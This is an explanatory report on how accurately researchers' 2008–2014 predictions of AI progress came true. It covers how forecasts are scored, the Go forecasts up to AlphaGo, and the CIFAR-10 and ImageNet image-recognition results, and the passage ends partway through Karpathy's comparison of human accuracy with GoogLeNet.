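# How well machine learning researchers of 2008–2014 predicted the following decade

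## What was predicted, and how a prediction is scored

Between 2008 and 2014, some researchers in machine learning, neuroscience and computer hardware publicly predicted what computers would be able to do, and by when. In machine learning, a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote out in full. The predictions covered the board game Go, the recognition of objects in photographs, speech, written language, the simulation of brains, the speed of chips, and the arrival of machines with the general abilities of a person. Many of the deadlines have passed. The period is a hard test for forecasters because, halfway through it, the field switched its main method to deep learning, which most researchers had set aside. The switch took about four years.

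### The field around 2008

A vision researcher in 2008 who wanted a program to recognise cats began by deciding what the program should measure. Raw pixel values are a poor guide because the same cat produces different pixels in brighter light. So the researcher used hand-designed features, which are measurements chosen by engineers. Two popular sets, SIFT and HOG, are essentially histograms. The program divides part of the image into blocks and records how strongly edges run in each direction within each block. These numbers went to a classifier, such as a support vector machine, which uses labelled examples to place a boundary between categories. Only this last step involved much learning. According to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), papers that introduced a new set of features and showed improved results were a prominent genre.

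Speech recognisers relied on two statistical tools. A hidden Markov model treats speech as a chain of unseen states, roughly fragments of sounds, and estimates how likely each state is to produce the recorded audio. An n-gram model estimates how likely a word is, given the word or two before it. Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, call both "standard techniques". Translation programs were also statistical. They counted which phrases matched across large collections of translated documents and used n-grams to pick the most fluent candidate. Game programs relied on search, looking ahead through possible moves and comparing the positions at the end. This had been enough to beat the world chess champion in 1997, but Go programs still lost to professionals when playing without a handicap.

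Artificial neural networks were a minority interest. These networks consist of layers of simple units. Each unit adds up its inputs, giving some more weight than others, and passes the result through a simple function to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples to bring the final output closer to the right answer. Deep learning means training networks with many layers, which learn their own internal features from data. In an image network, the early layers typically learn to respond to edges and the later ones to larger shapes, without an engineer specifying either.

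People in the field disagree about how small the minority was. *Fathers of the Deep Learning Revolution Receive ACM A.M. Turing Award*, the announcement of computing's highest prize for 2018 (copy hosted by DFKI), counts the winners Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among "a small group who remained committed" to neural networks by the early 2000s. In *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, Jürgen Schmidhuber, another pioneer of the method, disputes the winners' claim that mainstream researchers had largely forsaken convolutional networks, the type most used for images, until 2012. One such system won a traffic sign contest in 2011 and did twice as well as humans. All four men have a stake in this history, and a 2011 contest is weak evidence of opinion in 2008. *The De-democratization of AI* (2020) provides better evidence. It measured the prominence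 of keywords in papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2000 to 2018. Terms such as "convolutional neural network" hardly appear before 2012 and are very common afterwards, while support vector machines become less prominent.

The change came between 2012 and 2016. *From inference to prediction* (2026) reports that a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Deep learning took hold later in language research. In *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning* (2015), the Stanford researcher Christopher Manning thought it had reached his field in full force that year, but noted that the gains there were still smaller than the error cuts of 25% or 50% elsewhere. In March 2016 a program that combined deep networks with search beat one of the world's best Go players.

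*Dive into Deep Learning* describes the winning network of 2012 as "largely an evolutionary improvement" over LeNet, a network from 1995. So the method that took over was already in the literature in 2008, and a forecaster could have picked it, but it lacked enough data and computing power.

### What makes an old prediction scorable

Scoring a prediction requires its author, its date, a stated event and a deadline. In November 2014, Hinton said online, in a remark quoted by Manning, that he would be disappointed if in five years' time there was nothing that could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened". This prediction has an author, a date and a deadline, but the event is vague, because a program that captions a ten-second clip of a dog catching a ball might or might not count. It is also unclear how likely Hinton thought the event was, since "disappointed" could mean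 a 60% chance or a 95% one.

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy had the same problem on a larger scale when it studied long-range forecasts from past decades for lessons. Its *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* contrasts a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000, which anyone can check, with a 1964 forecast that automation would by then have reached "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". A program that passes IQ tests and does nothing else might satisfy the second. Even a precise forecast can be hard to score. A 1980 forecast that 400 cities would have passed a million inhabitants by 2000 was difficult to check because sources lacked figures for that exact year and a city's boundaries can be drawn in different ways.

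Some vague predictions can still be scored because every reasonable reading gives the same verdict. In July 2014, three Berkeley vision researchers wrote in *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* that features from convolutional networks seemed "poised to quickly replace engineered representations". "Quickly" sets no deadline, so the timing can't be scored, but they were right that convolutional features would replace engineered ones.

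The scorer's choices can change the result substantially. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, of which only 95 gave a date for a machine with human-level abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, taking the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. This required deciding whether a phrase like "within thirty years" was a range or an end date. For a prediction made in 2012, the first reading gives 2027 and the second gives 2042.

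How a prediction was obtained also matters. A survey puts the same question to everyone, including people who would never volunteer a date, but respondents rarely get to explain how they interpreted it. *Accuracy of AI Predictions*, from AI Impacts, a group that collects forecasts about AI, describes two researchers whom an interviewer asked about human-level AI. One took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly human principles. The other preferred to ask when machines could do around 80% of human jobs. A short questionnaire would have recorded a year from each without showing that they had different questions in mind.

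A bet, such as one made in 2014 about learning without labels, has to specify the event and the deadline in advance. Someone who accepts even odds presumably thinks their side is more likely to win, though some people bet for fun or publicity. Project promises are harder to interpret, because a laboratory that tells a funder what it will build in ten years is partly forecasting and partly selling, and it has some control over the outcome. Remarks to journalists tend to be the least precise, since the speaker improvises the wording and the reporter chooses which sentence to print.

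Each prediction raises three separate questions: whether the date was right, whether the forecaster foresaw the method, and whether a supposed ceiling on performance was real. A prediction can be right on one and wrong on another. For example, someone in 2010 could have named the right year for a milestone in computer vision while expecting it to come from better hand-designed features. The date would count as a success, but it would be a poor reason to trust that person's next forecast. Claims about ceilings often have no date. If a researcher says that programs will level off at some error rate, one program that does better refutes the claim, whereas years without such a program only make it more plausible.

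A last distinction is between capability (whether a machine can do a task) and adoption (whether most people or firms use a machine for it). Moore and Marxer report a 2009 survey of speech researchers that asked about both. The median respondent expected speech recognition to match the average human transcriber in 2035, but answered "never" when asked when most text would be "created using continuous speech recognition". These answers are consistent, since people may prefer to type even if dictation works perfectly. Scoring the second answer as a claim about accuracy would make these researchers seem more pessimistic about the technology than their answers showed.

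### Date error, calibration and the Brier score

Date error is the predicted year minus the year the event happened. A forecast of 2025 for an event that happened in 2016 has a date error of +9, where the plus sign means the forecast was too late. If the forecast was 2015 and the event has still not happened in late 2026, the error is at best −11, and its size grows every year that the event does not happen. A forecast of "never" has no date error, even if the event happens. Date error also ignores how far ahead the forecast looked, although missing by nine years is a better result on a forty-year forecast than on an eleven-year one.

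For forecasts with probabilities, the usual measure goes back to a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. In its common modern form the Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of forecasts, pᵢ is the probability that the forecaster gave to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Suppose an invented researcher in 2010 gives probabilities for four events by 2020:

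| Event | Stated probability | Happened by 2020? | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | 0.01 |
| B | 0.7 | yes | 0.09 |
| C | 0.6 | no | 0.36 |
| D | 0.2 | no | 0.04 |

The squared differences sum to 0.50, so the researcher's score is 0.125. This is better than the 0.25 that someone who always says 50% gets whatever happens. If event D had happened, that one fairly confident miss would have raised D's term from 0.04 to 0.64 and the score to 0.275, slightly worse than always saying 50%.

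Brier wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to state a probability other than the one they believed, and the squared difference has that property. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and states p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². Its derivative with respect to p is 2(p − q), so the expected score is lowest when p = q. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% has an expected score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%.

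His original formula added up the squared differences for both outcomes, rain and no rain, so its values are double the ones here. On the modern scale, his ten sample forecasts scored 0.095. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.21. This comparison with the base rate is the useful one, but most AI forecasts lack it. Weather offices can take a base rate from decades of records, but nobody had one for machines reaching a given skill for the first time. Open Philanthropy found such baselines missing from most long-range forecasts of any kind, which makes it hard to tell a good forecaster from one who picked easy questions.

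A forecaster is calibrated if things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes many forecasts. Even a perfectly calibrated person who makes ten independent forecasts at 70% will see five or fewer come true about 15% of the time. A single forecast can't show whether someone is calibrated, because the observed frequency can only be 0% or 100%, and a stated 70% is compatible with either. Asking more people about the same event doesn't fix this. If twenty researchers all give one program a 10% chance of winning by 2016 and it wins, their forecasts have been tested against only one event.

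Most predictions from 2008 to 2014 are even harder to score, because they give a date without a probability. As AI Impacts points out, one person may "predict" the year by which an event is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain. Both might say 2025. If the event happens in 2016, both have a date error of +9, even though the second person may have thought there was a 50% chance of it happening by 2017.

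### Which predictions people remember

People repeat striking failures more often than dull successes, which makes forecasters look worse than they were. Suppose a hundred researchers each make a forecast, and twenty of them are off by more than ten years. If people keep quoting half of those twenty but only one in twenty of the others, fourteen forecasts remain in circulation and ten of them are badly wrong. The failure rate among the quoted forecasts is 71%, although the true rate is 20%. Counting failures also favors vague forecasters, because a prediction that something will happen "eventually" can't be proved wrong the way a prediction for 2015 can.

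The early history of AI probably contains an example of this. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a revised version of the collection that Armstrong and Sotala used, contains only six public predictions from before 1980, and the dates in them are probably systematically earlier than those in later predictions. Yet AI Impacts reports that a 1970s survey of 67 computer scientists found them "not especially optimistic". That generation's reputation for wild optimism may be due in good part to the few who made public predictions. In the same dataset, people who make public statements give earlier dates for human-level AI than comparable people who answer surveys. AI Impacts guesses that this shifts the median by less than a decade, and that drawing on groups already selected for optimism shifts it by about two decades.

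Studies of forecasts can also go wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases and concluded that experts are generally overconfident. Because the five predictions were chosen for their fame, they can show how an argument goes wrong but not how often. Armstrong and Sotala's best-known result, published in 2012, was that experts' dates for AI looked just like those of non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, reported that this result rested on a spreadsheet mistake, and both men agreed that it did.

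Few predictions from 2008–2014 survive, and those that do are not a random sample. Counting the hits and misses among them therefore can't measure how well the profession as a whole foresaw the decade. Surveys are the partial exception, because their organisers recorded all the answers, including the forgettable ones.

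## Go: when would a program beat the best players?

Forecasts about Go are easier to score than most, because a match has a winner and a date. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. A weaker player can start with a few extra stones on the board, and the size of this handicap measures the gap in skill. One amateur grade, or dan, is worth roughly one stone. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 dan to 9 dan, with much smaller differences in skill between grades.

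### Why the chess recipe failed

By 2008 programmers knew how to build a strong chess program. The program searches a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those, and so on. Where the search has to stop, the program scores the position. In chess the scoring rule can be fairly crude, such as adding up the values of the pieces, with a bonus for standing on useful squares. The program then picks the move that leads to the best score it can force.

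Searching the tree of moves and scoring positions are both harder in Go than in chess. According to *Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), an article by three computer games researchers, a chess player has about 40 moves to choose from, while a Go player can have more than 250. Looking four moves ahead therefore means considering about 2.6 million lines of play in chess and 3.9 billion in Go. A game of Go also lasts around 350 moves, compared with 50 in chess.

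Scoring the positions is the harder problem. Go stones are all alike, and their value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture them, which may not become clear for a hundred moves. A program might have to search between a thousand and a million positions to work out whether a single group of stones will be captured. A typical game can have more than ten such groups at once, each affecting its neighbours. Strong players judge positions by eye and often can't explain how, so nobody knew what to write into the program.

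### Monte Carlo tree search

In 2006 programmers found a way to do without the scoring rule. The French programmer Rémi Coulom called his version Monte Carlo tree search and won a tournament with it that January, using his program Crazy Stone. The program needs to know only the rules of Go. It repeats four steps, thousands of times per move:

1. Starting from the current position, follow the tree of moves examined so far down to a position at its edge.
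2. From there, play random legal moves for both sides until the game ends.
3. Record who won, update the win count of every position along the path, and forget the random moves.
4. Add one new position to the tree.

The value of a position is the share of random games won from it. If random play wins 73% of the time after move A and 54% after move B, A is probably better, even though both sides played badly.

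The first step needs a rule for choosing which branch to follow. A program that always took the most successful branch might abandon a good move after two unlucky games, while one that treated all branches equally would waste most of its time. The best-known rule, UCT, gives each move the score

w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of simulated games through that move, w is the number won, N is the number of games through the position above it, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials. Suppose that after 100 games, move A has won 60 of 90 and move B has won 5 of 10. With c = 0.5, A scores 0.78 and B scores 0.84, so the next game goes to B, although A has the better record.

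When time runs out, the program normally plays the move with the most wins, not the one with the highest win percentage. Schaeffer and his co-authors give the example of a move with 7 wins in 10 games and another with 65,000 in 100,000. The second has a lower percentage but is the safer choice.

The method also let Go programs benefit more from faster hardware. Between about 2000 and 2006, faster processors had hardly helped them, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. Now a program could use extra speed to simulate more games, and programmers could split these games among many processors. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional without a handicap, though on a small board of 9 by 9 lines.

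### Forecasts from 2007 to 2012

Feng-hsiung Hsu helped build Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), he predicted that the same brute-force approach could produce a Go machine of world-champion level within ten years. His extrapolation from hardware speed was unusually explicit. Deep Blue searched 200 million positions a second. Hsu expected a single new chip to be 100 times as fast, the use of 480 such chips to multiply the speed by another 100, and ten more years of progress in chip-making to multiply it by 100 again. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue.

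He also expected two techniques for discarding hopeless branches to cut the effective number of choices per turn to about the fourth root of the number of legal moves. A position with 200 legal moves would behave as if it had fewer than four, which would keep the tree about as small as Deep Blue's. The millionfold speedup could then be used for the extensive search needed to score each position at the end of a branch.

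Hsu predicted the date correctly but was wrong about the method. No brute-force machine of this kind ever beat a top player, and he had expected Monte Carlo methods to play no significant role. An online reply, *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, objected that Monte Carlo search was "obviously" the most promising direction. Hsu's forecast was also partly a pitch for a student project he was organising at Microsoft to test his ideas.

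The best-known wager on computer Go concerned amateur play. In 1997 Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan, a strong amateur level. John Tromp, a researcher who played just below that level, found the answers too optimistic and bet Cook $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011. Tromp beat the program Many Faces of Go 4–0 in London in the last days of December 2010, according to American Go E-Journal's *John Tromp Faces a New Challenger in Shodan Go Bet Rerun* (2012). In January 2012 he played another program, Zen19, and lost 3–1.

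Tromp won the bet partly because the strongest program, Zen, was not entered in the 2010 match. Before the match, computer-go.info, a site that documents such events, noted that Zen had reached 3 dan on the online server KGS in 2009 and ought to be able to beat him. Tromp had also improved by about two grades since 1997, so a program had to be stronger to win. A program that could have beaten him at his 1997 strength probably existed before the deadline.

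In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who writes the Go program Aya, extrapolated from past progress that programs would overtake the best humans in about four years. The same calculation a year later gave a similar answer. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, collected ratings and match results and found that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. By 2012 Zen19 had reached 5 dan on KGS. On computer-go.info's scale, where a professional grade is worth a third of a stone, the top professional rank is equivalent to about amateur 9 dan. At one stone a year, programs would close that four-stone gap in 2016. The rating systems don't match exactly, and an error of up to two stones either way would put the date anywhere between 2014 and 2018.

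Match results gave a rough check on this, though from very few games. American Go E-Journal reported that in March 2012 Zen beat a leading Japanese professional twice, first with a five-stone handicap and then with four. Computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as worth three and a half stones, so the same rate of progress would have closed the gap in late 2015.

Progress was also less steady than "one stone a year" suggests. In an annual contest that ran until 2000, programs played strong teenagers for prizes that grew as the handicap shrank. In Grace's data, the record improved from a handicap of seventeen stones to thirteen in one year, and at another time did not change for three years. Someone who extrapolated from a few unrepresentative years could have been off by a decade.

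### The show of hands in June 2012

In June 2012 ACM, a professional society for computing, held a conference in San Francisco for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Someone asked Ken Thompson, a creator of the Unix operating system and a pioneer of computer chess, when a program would master Go. Thompson recalled that participants at a computer chess championship around 1980 had guessed when a machine would beat the world champion, and everyone but him had been far too optimistic. The moderator then polled the audience about Go, counting down in steps of ten years. Only one man was standing at "less than ten years", and people laughed.

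The recording doesn't show that the Turing Award winners as a group were wrong about Go. ACM (2012) counted more than 1,000 attendees, of whom just over 30 were laureates, and a show of hands doesn't record who voted for what. A large part of the audience also seems not to have voted. ACM's official programme (2012) lists Thompson on the panel about computer systems, so the question probably came up there and not in the session on artificial intelligence.

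The question was also ambiguous, because "fifty years" could mean "within fifty years" or "about fifty years from now". If everyone had understood it the first way, no new hands would have gone up as the number fell, because anyone who expected success within fifty years also expected it within ninety. But new hands went up at fifty, so at least some people were picking the nearest date. A fair number chose ten years, which was right if they meant "within ten years" and six years too late if they meant "around 2022". Someone who had already answered "within ten years" might reasonably have thought they didn't need to answer the last question.

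Even so, the audience was probably too pessimistic, since many people chose dates decades away. Thompson probably added to the pessimism by telling his story as a warning against optimism just before the moderator asked for a public vote. The story was a strange argument for caution, because his own forecast for chess had been 2011, which was fourteen years too late.

### Forecasts from 2014 and early 2015

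By 2014 progress had slowed. Crazy Stone beat a Japanese professional with a four-stone handicap in 2013 and another in March 2014, but Zen had already won with the same handicap in 2012. After the 2014 match, a reporter asked Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," he said, adding that he did not like to make predictions. He gave no reasons. The lack of progress since 2012 would have been a decent one, though the longer trend still pointed to about 2018.

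Two months after that interview appeared, Schaeffer and his co-authors were more hopeful. They acknowledged the slowdown but believed that programs would "eventually" match the best humans, though they set no date, if researchers kept refining Monte Carlo search and added "a dash of knowledge". This meant things like small patterns of stones that suggest a natural reply, which would make the simulated games a little less random. Their advice on evaluating positions was to "skip the evaluation process entirely".

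The most distant forecast came from David Levy, an organiser and author in computer chess. Just before the match that proved him wrong, he wrote in HuffPost UK's *The Games Computers Play* that he had been telling people a program would reach world-champion level in about 2035. He cited the number of possible moves and experts' inability to put their knowledge into words. He reasoned that programmers could not make rapid progress if masters could not explain what "better shape" meant.

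Levy was right that Go masters could not explain their knowledge, but his conclusion followed only if programmers had to write that knowledge in by hand. The method that eventually won could learn it from examples. Levy's excellent record of predictions about chess did little to help him predict Go. In 1968 he bet that no computer would beat him at chess within ten years, and won. He later named 1997 as the first year in which a program would beat a reigning world chess champion.

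Michael Bowling, who had recently led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, gave a much shorter estimate when asked at a conference in early 2015, saying superhuman Go would take at most five years. His estimate falls just outside the period, and he knew that programmers had started trying deep networks on Go in late 2014, which forecasters in 2012 did not. Both his estimate and Levy's were published only after a program had beaten a professional, so they are weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance.

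### AlphaGo

In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, played a private match against Fan Hui, the European champion. Silver and Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo*, reported that the program won all five formal games, the first time a program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board. Fan won two of five informal games played at a faster pace, and as a 2-dan professional he was two stones or more below the top players. In March 2016 AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players of the previous decade, and won four games to one.

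AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two deep networks. The policy network predicts which moves a strong player would consider in a position, so the search can ignore most of the 250 options. DeepMind first trained it on 30 million moves from human games, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time. The previous record was 44%. Copies of the network then played each other, and training reinforced the moves that led to wins. The value network estimates who will win from a position, so the search can evaluate it without following the game to the end. AlphaGo still played simulated games, but with sensible moves instead of random ones.

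Schaeffer and his co-authors had wanted to avoid using an evaluation function because nobody could write one, but DeepMind trained a network to serve as one. They were right that tree search would be part of the answer, but the "dash of knowledge" accounted for most of the improvement. The policy network could beat the best existing programs without any search. Hsu's forecast looks worse on this point, since AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions against Fan than Deep Blue had in chess.

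Taking the Lee match as the event, the forecasts score as follows.

| Forecaster | Made in | Expected date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | by 2017 | met the deadline |
| Yamashita | 2011 | about 2015 | date error −1 |
| Coulom | 2014 | about 2024 | date error +8 |
| Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto | 2014 | "eventually" | came true, no date to score |
| Levy | before 2016 | about 2035 | date error +19 |
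| Bowling | early 2015 | by early 2020 | met the deadline |

Lee was not the top-ranked player in 2016, and Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, prefers to use 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie. Using 2017 lowers each date error by one year and changes little else.

None of these people gave a probability. The closest thing to one predates the period. In August 1997, players on the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game, put the chance of a computer Go champion before 2020 at about 60% (Finney, 1997, *Re: Computers and games*). As a single forecast, that has a Brier score of 0.16, which is rather good for a forecast made twenty-two years ahead.

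### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

When DeepMind announced the win over Fan, it wrote that experts had expected to wait "at least another 10 years". Miles Brundage, a researcher who studied AI forecasting, disputed this soon afterwards. He pointed out that nobody had surveyed experts on Go properly and that opinion was divided. He and others had publicly called Coulom's estimate too pessimistic before the result came out, and Yamashita's extrapolation had missed by a year. Brundage thought AlphaGo was impressive but that people should be somewhat less surprised than they were.

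He also argued that a fair comparison has to allow for resources. Crazy Stone and Zen were each built by one or two people, while AlphaGo had a team of 15 to 20. The version of AlphaGo that played Fan ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, according to computer-go.info, while Zen's 2012 handicap wins came from four PCs. DeepMind's tests showed that changing only the hardware could move AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength. At a gathering of game-AI specialists about a year earlier, people had generally agreed that a serious effort by a company like Google could speed up progress, which would explain why AlphaGo arrived early.

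Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects AI progress to come in sudden jumps, doubted this deflation. Good evidence supports him. On a single machine, AlphaGo won all but one of 500 games against the other leading programs, and it still beat them after giving them a handicap of four stones, or free moves. At one stone a year, a lead of about four stones is nearly four years of progress.

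Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against other programs, a lead too large for hardware to explain. In the Elo system, which turns win rates into rating points, that record corresponds to a gap of about 1,080 points. Grace found that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, and that each further doubling added less. Even at a constant 100 points per doubling, a rival would need about 11 doublings, or nearly 2,000 times the computing power, to catch up. The 1,080-point gap overstates AlphaGo's lead over the best programs, because the 500 games included weaker opponents. Still, most of the single-machine version's gain must have come from its neural networks.

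Much of the disagreement about whether AlphaGo was a jump is about the baseline. It was a jump compared with its rivals in 2015, but it was nearly on schedule compared with the line from 2012, which puts the best program at almost 9 dan in March 2016. Ordinary programs had fallen behind that line, and AlphaGo closed the gap all at once. Other programmers were starting to make similar gains on a smaller scale. Facebook's program gained two or three grades within months by using deep networks, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan in January 2016.

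Extrapolating the long-term trend predicted the year better than Coulom or Levy did, though both knew far more about game programs than most people. Yamashita deserves credit for publishing his extrapolation in advance, because anyone who repeats the calculation today already knows which starting point works. But the trend did not show that a single program would bring several years of progress at once, which mattered to anyone who expected machines to catch up with professionals gradually.

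### Learning a game from its rules

In 2014, Schaeffer and his co-authors also wrote about general game playing, in which a program receives the rules of an unfamiliar game and has to play it well. Some programs tried to deduce useful knowledge from the rules, and others tried to learn by playing against themselves. The researchers wrote that neither approach had proven effective and that there had been "no truly successful approaches to machine learning in this sphere". Nearly all the entrants at recent competitions had relied on Monte Carlo search instead.

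This was a fair description of 2014, but it was soon out of date. In October 2017 DeepMind presented a version of AlphaGo that had learned only by playing itself, one of the two approaches that had failed in the competitions. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke. In December, AlphaZero applied the same learning method to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go. Given only the rules, the method produced programs that beat the strongest existing ones at all three games.

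AlphaZero did not quite solve the problem they had described. A competition program has to cope with new rules at short notice, whereas DeepMind used thousands of specialised chips to train a separate network for each game. The three authors had looked forward to a program that could conquer any game "without a bit of knowledge to its name". AlphaZero started that way, but by the end of training each network held a lot of knowledge about its game. Its search also no longer relied on the random playouts used in earlier programs.

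## Image recognition: how close were machines to human accuracy?

Ranks and handicaps showed how far Go programs were behind people, but for most image tests nobody had measured how well people did. Andrej Karpathy, a graduate student in computer vision, measured human accuracy in April 2011 on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny colour photographs in ten categories, such as birds, cats and trucks. Programs train on 50,000 of the photographs and then label the other 10,000.

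In *Lessons learned from manually classifying CIFAR-10* (2011), Karpathy reports labelling 400 test images himself and getting about 94% right, with a sampling error of roughly two points either way. The best program at the time scored about 80%. He thought it would be hard to do much better, though programs might reach around 85–90%.

His main reason was a lack of training data. The bird category covers many species, at every angle and magnification. Cats and dogs vary even more in pose, and sometimes only the head is visible. He looked up the training images most similar to particular test images and concluded that 50,000 examples were too few to cover everything in the test. His own 94% accuracy was consistent with this explanation, because he had seen cats all his life and the program had only the training set to learn from.

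The existing results also gave little reason to expect a large jump in accuracy. The 80% program, by Adam Coates and colleagues, learned only a single layer of features from data. It grouped small patches of the training images into 4,000 clusters and described a new image by how closely its parts resembled each cluster. With 1,600 clusters it scored 77%, and with randomly chosen patches in place of the clusters it still scored 74%. Learning the features therefore added about three points, and increasing their number from 1,600 to 4,000 added about three more.

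The best networks reached about 92% accuracy by September 2014 and 95% in 2015, when Karpathy added a note to his post calling the prediction "way off". The training set had not grown, so the limit he had attributed to the data came mostly from the methods. By 2020 the best networks were above 99%, although researchers had first trained them on much larger collections of images.

### ImageNet and the network of 2012

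ImageNet was the data set that changed the field. Its creators, Fei-Fei Li and Jia Deng, describe the project in the slides of a talk, *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017). They took their categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy, and collected candidate pictures for each one from the internet. People then had to check the pictures, which the team estimated would take one person about 19 years of nonstop work. The team instead hired 49,000 online workers from 167 countries, and released the first version in 2009.

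Li and Deng wanted to shift attention from better models to more data. In 2017 they recalled that they had expected breakthroughs in object recognition, but not the return of neural networks, the method that benefited from the data. Although they said this in hindsight rather than in a forecast made at the time, their account is believable because they admit what they missed.

From 2010 the team ran an annual contest on part of the collection, with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per image and was wrong only if all five missed. The best error rate in 2010 was 28.2%, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020). In 2011 it was 25.8%. AlexNet, the network that won in 2012, reached 15.3%. At the earlier pace, programs would have taken until about 2016 to reach that rate, though two results are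 weak evidence of a trend. The 2012 runner-up, which still relied on hand-designed features, did slightly worse than the 2011 winner.

AlexNet is a convolutional network. Its first layer slides small filters, which are grids of adjustable weights, across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern appears. Because the network uses the same weights at every position, it doesn't have to learn to detect an edge separately in each part of the image. Four more convolutional layers combine these responses into larger patterns, and three ordinary layers turn the result into scores for the 1,000 categories.

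*Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) attributes AlexNet's success to its size, the amount of labelled data and "a few twists" on LeCun's earlier design. One twist was a simpler unit that outputs max(x, 0), which is its input if positive and zero otherwise. The output of older units levels off when their input is large, so adjusting their weights has almost no effect and learning slows down. Another twist was dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step so that the network doesn't rely on a few units that have memorised particular images.

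AlexNet had about 60 million weights, so the main danger was that it would memorise its training pictures. A network of that size can fit a few thousand pictures perfectly without learning what the members of a category have in common. Using a million pictures makes memorising much harder, but it also requires far more arithmetic. Graphics chips helped because they can do thousands of multiplications at once. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained AlexNet on two gaming cards in five to six days.

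### Would the result carry over to detection?

At the contest's workshop in October 2012, researchers argued over how much AlexNet's victory meant. Girshick and colleagues reduce the dispute to how far the result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, an older contest with 20 categories. Detection requires a program to draw a box around every object as well as name it. Progress on this task had been slow since 2010, consisting mostly of small gains from combining existing systems.

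The doubts were reasonable. A program can use grass as a clue that a photograph contains sheep, but the grass doesn't show where each sheep is. PASCAL VOC 2012 also had only about 5,700 training images, far too few to train a network like AlexNet.

Girshick and his colleagues at Berkeley answered the question about a year later with a system called R-CNN. It works in four steps:

1. An existing program proposes about 2,000 regions of the image that might contain an object.
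2. R-CNN stretches or squeezes each region to a fixed size and feeds it to a network of AlexNet's design, which turns it into 4,096 numbers.
3. A separate support vector machine for each category scores those numbers.
4. Where boxes for the same category overlap heavily, R-CNN keeps only the one with the highest score.

Because detection data was scarce, the researchers trained the network first on ImageNet's labels and then on the small detection set. The second stage added 8 percentage points. This dependence on human labels became the subject of a wager in 2014.

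Researchers usually score detection by mean average precision. For each category, they rank a program's boxes by confidence and check what share are correct as they go down the list. They average these shares within each category, then across categories. On the 2010 version of PASCAL VOC, R-CNN scored 53.7%, against 33.4% for a popular system based on HOG features.

That comparison slightly overstates R-CNN's improvement, since the best earlier system had reached 40.4%. To judge the features, it is better to compare R-CNN with an older system that used the same region proposals but described them with hand-designed features, and scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% before a final step that adjusts the boxes, so about 15 points of the improvement came from the new way of describing and classifying regions.

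The Berkeley result explains why the July 2014 forecast that convolutional features would quickly replace engineered ones was so confident. Ross Girshick and Jitendra Malik, who made the forecast with a third researcher, had built R-CNN and had already seen convolutional features succeed at object detection, where people doubted them most. Li and Deng report that the winning score in ImageNet's own detection contest rose from 23% in 2013 to 66% in 2016.

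### Karpathy against the network

GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in the 2014 classification contest, had an error rate of 6.7%. To find out how a person would do, Karpathy, by then at Stanford, built a web page that showed an image beside the 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each category (*What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*, Karpathy, 2014). His lab mates found the task very hard. Even after he used GoogLeNet's predictions to cut the list to about 100 categories, they got 13–15% of the images wrong.

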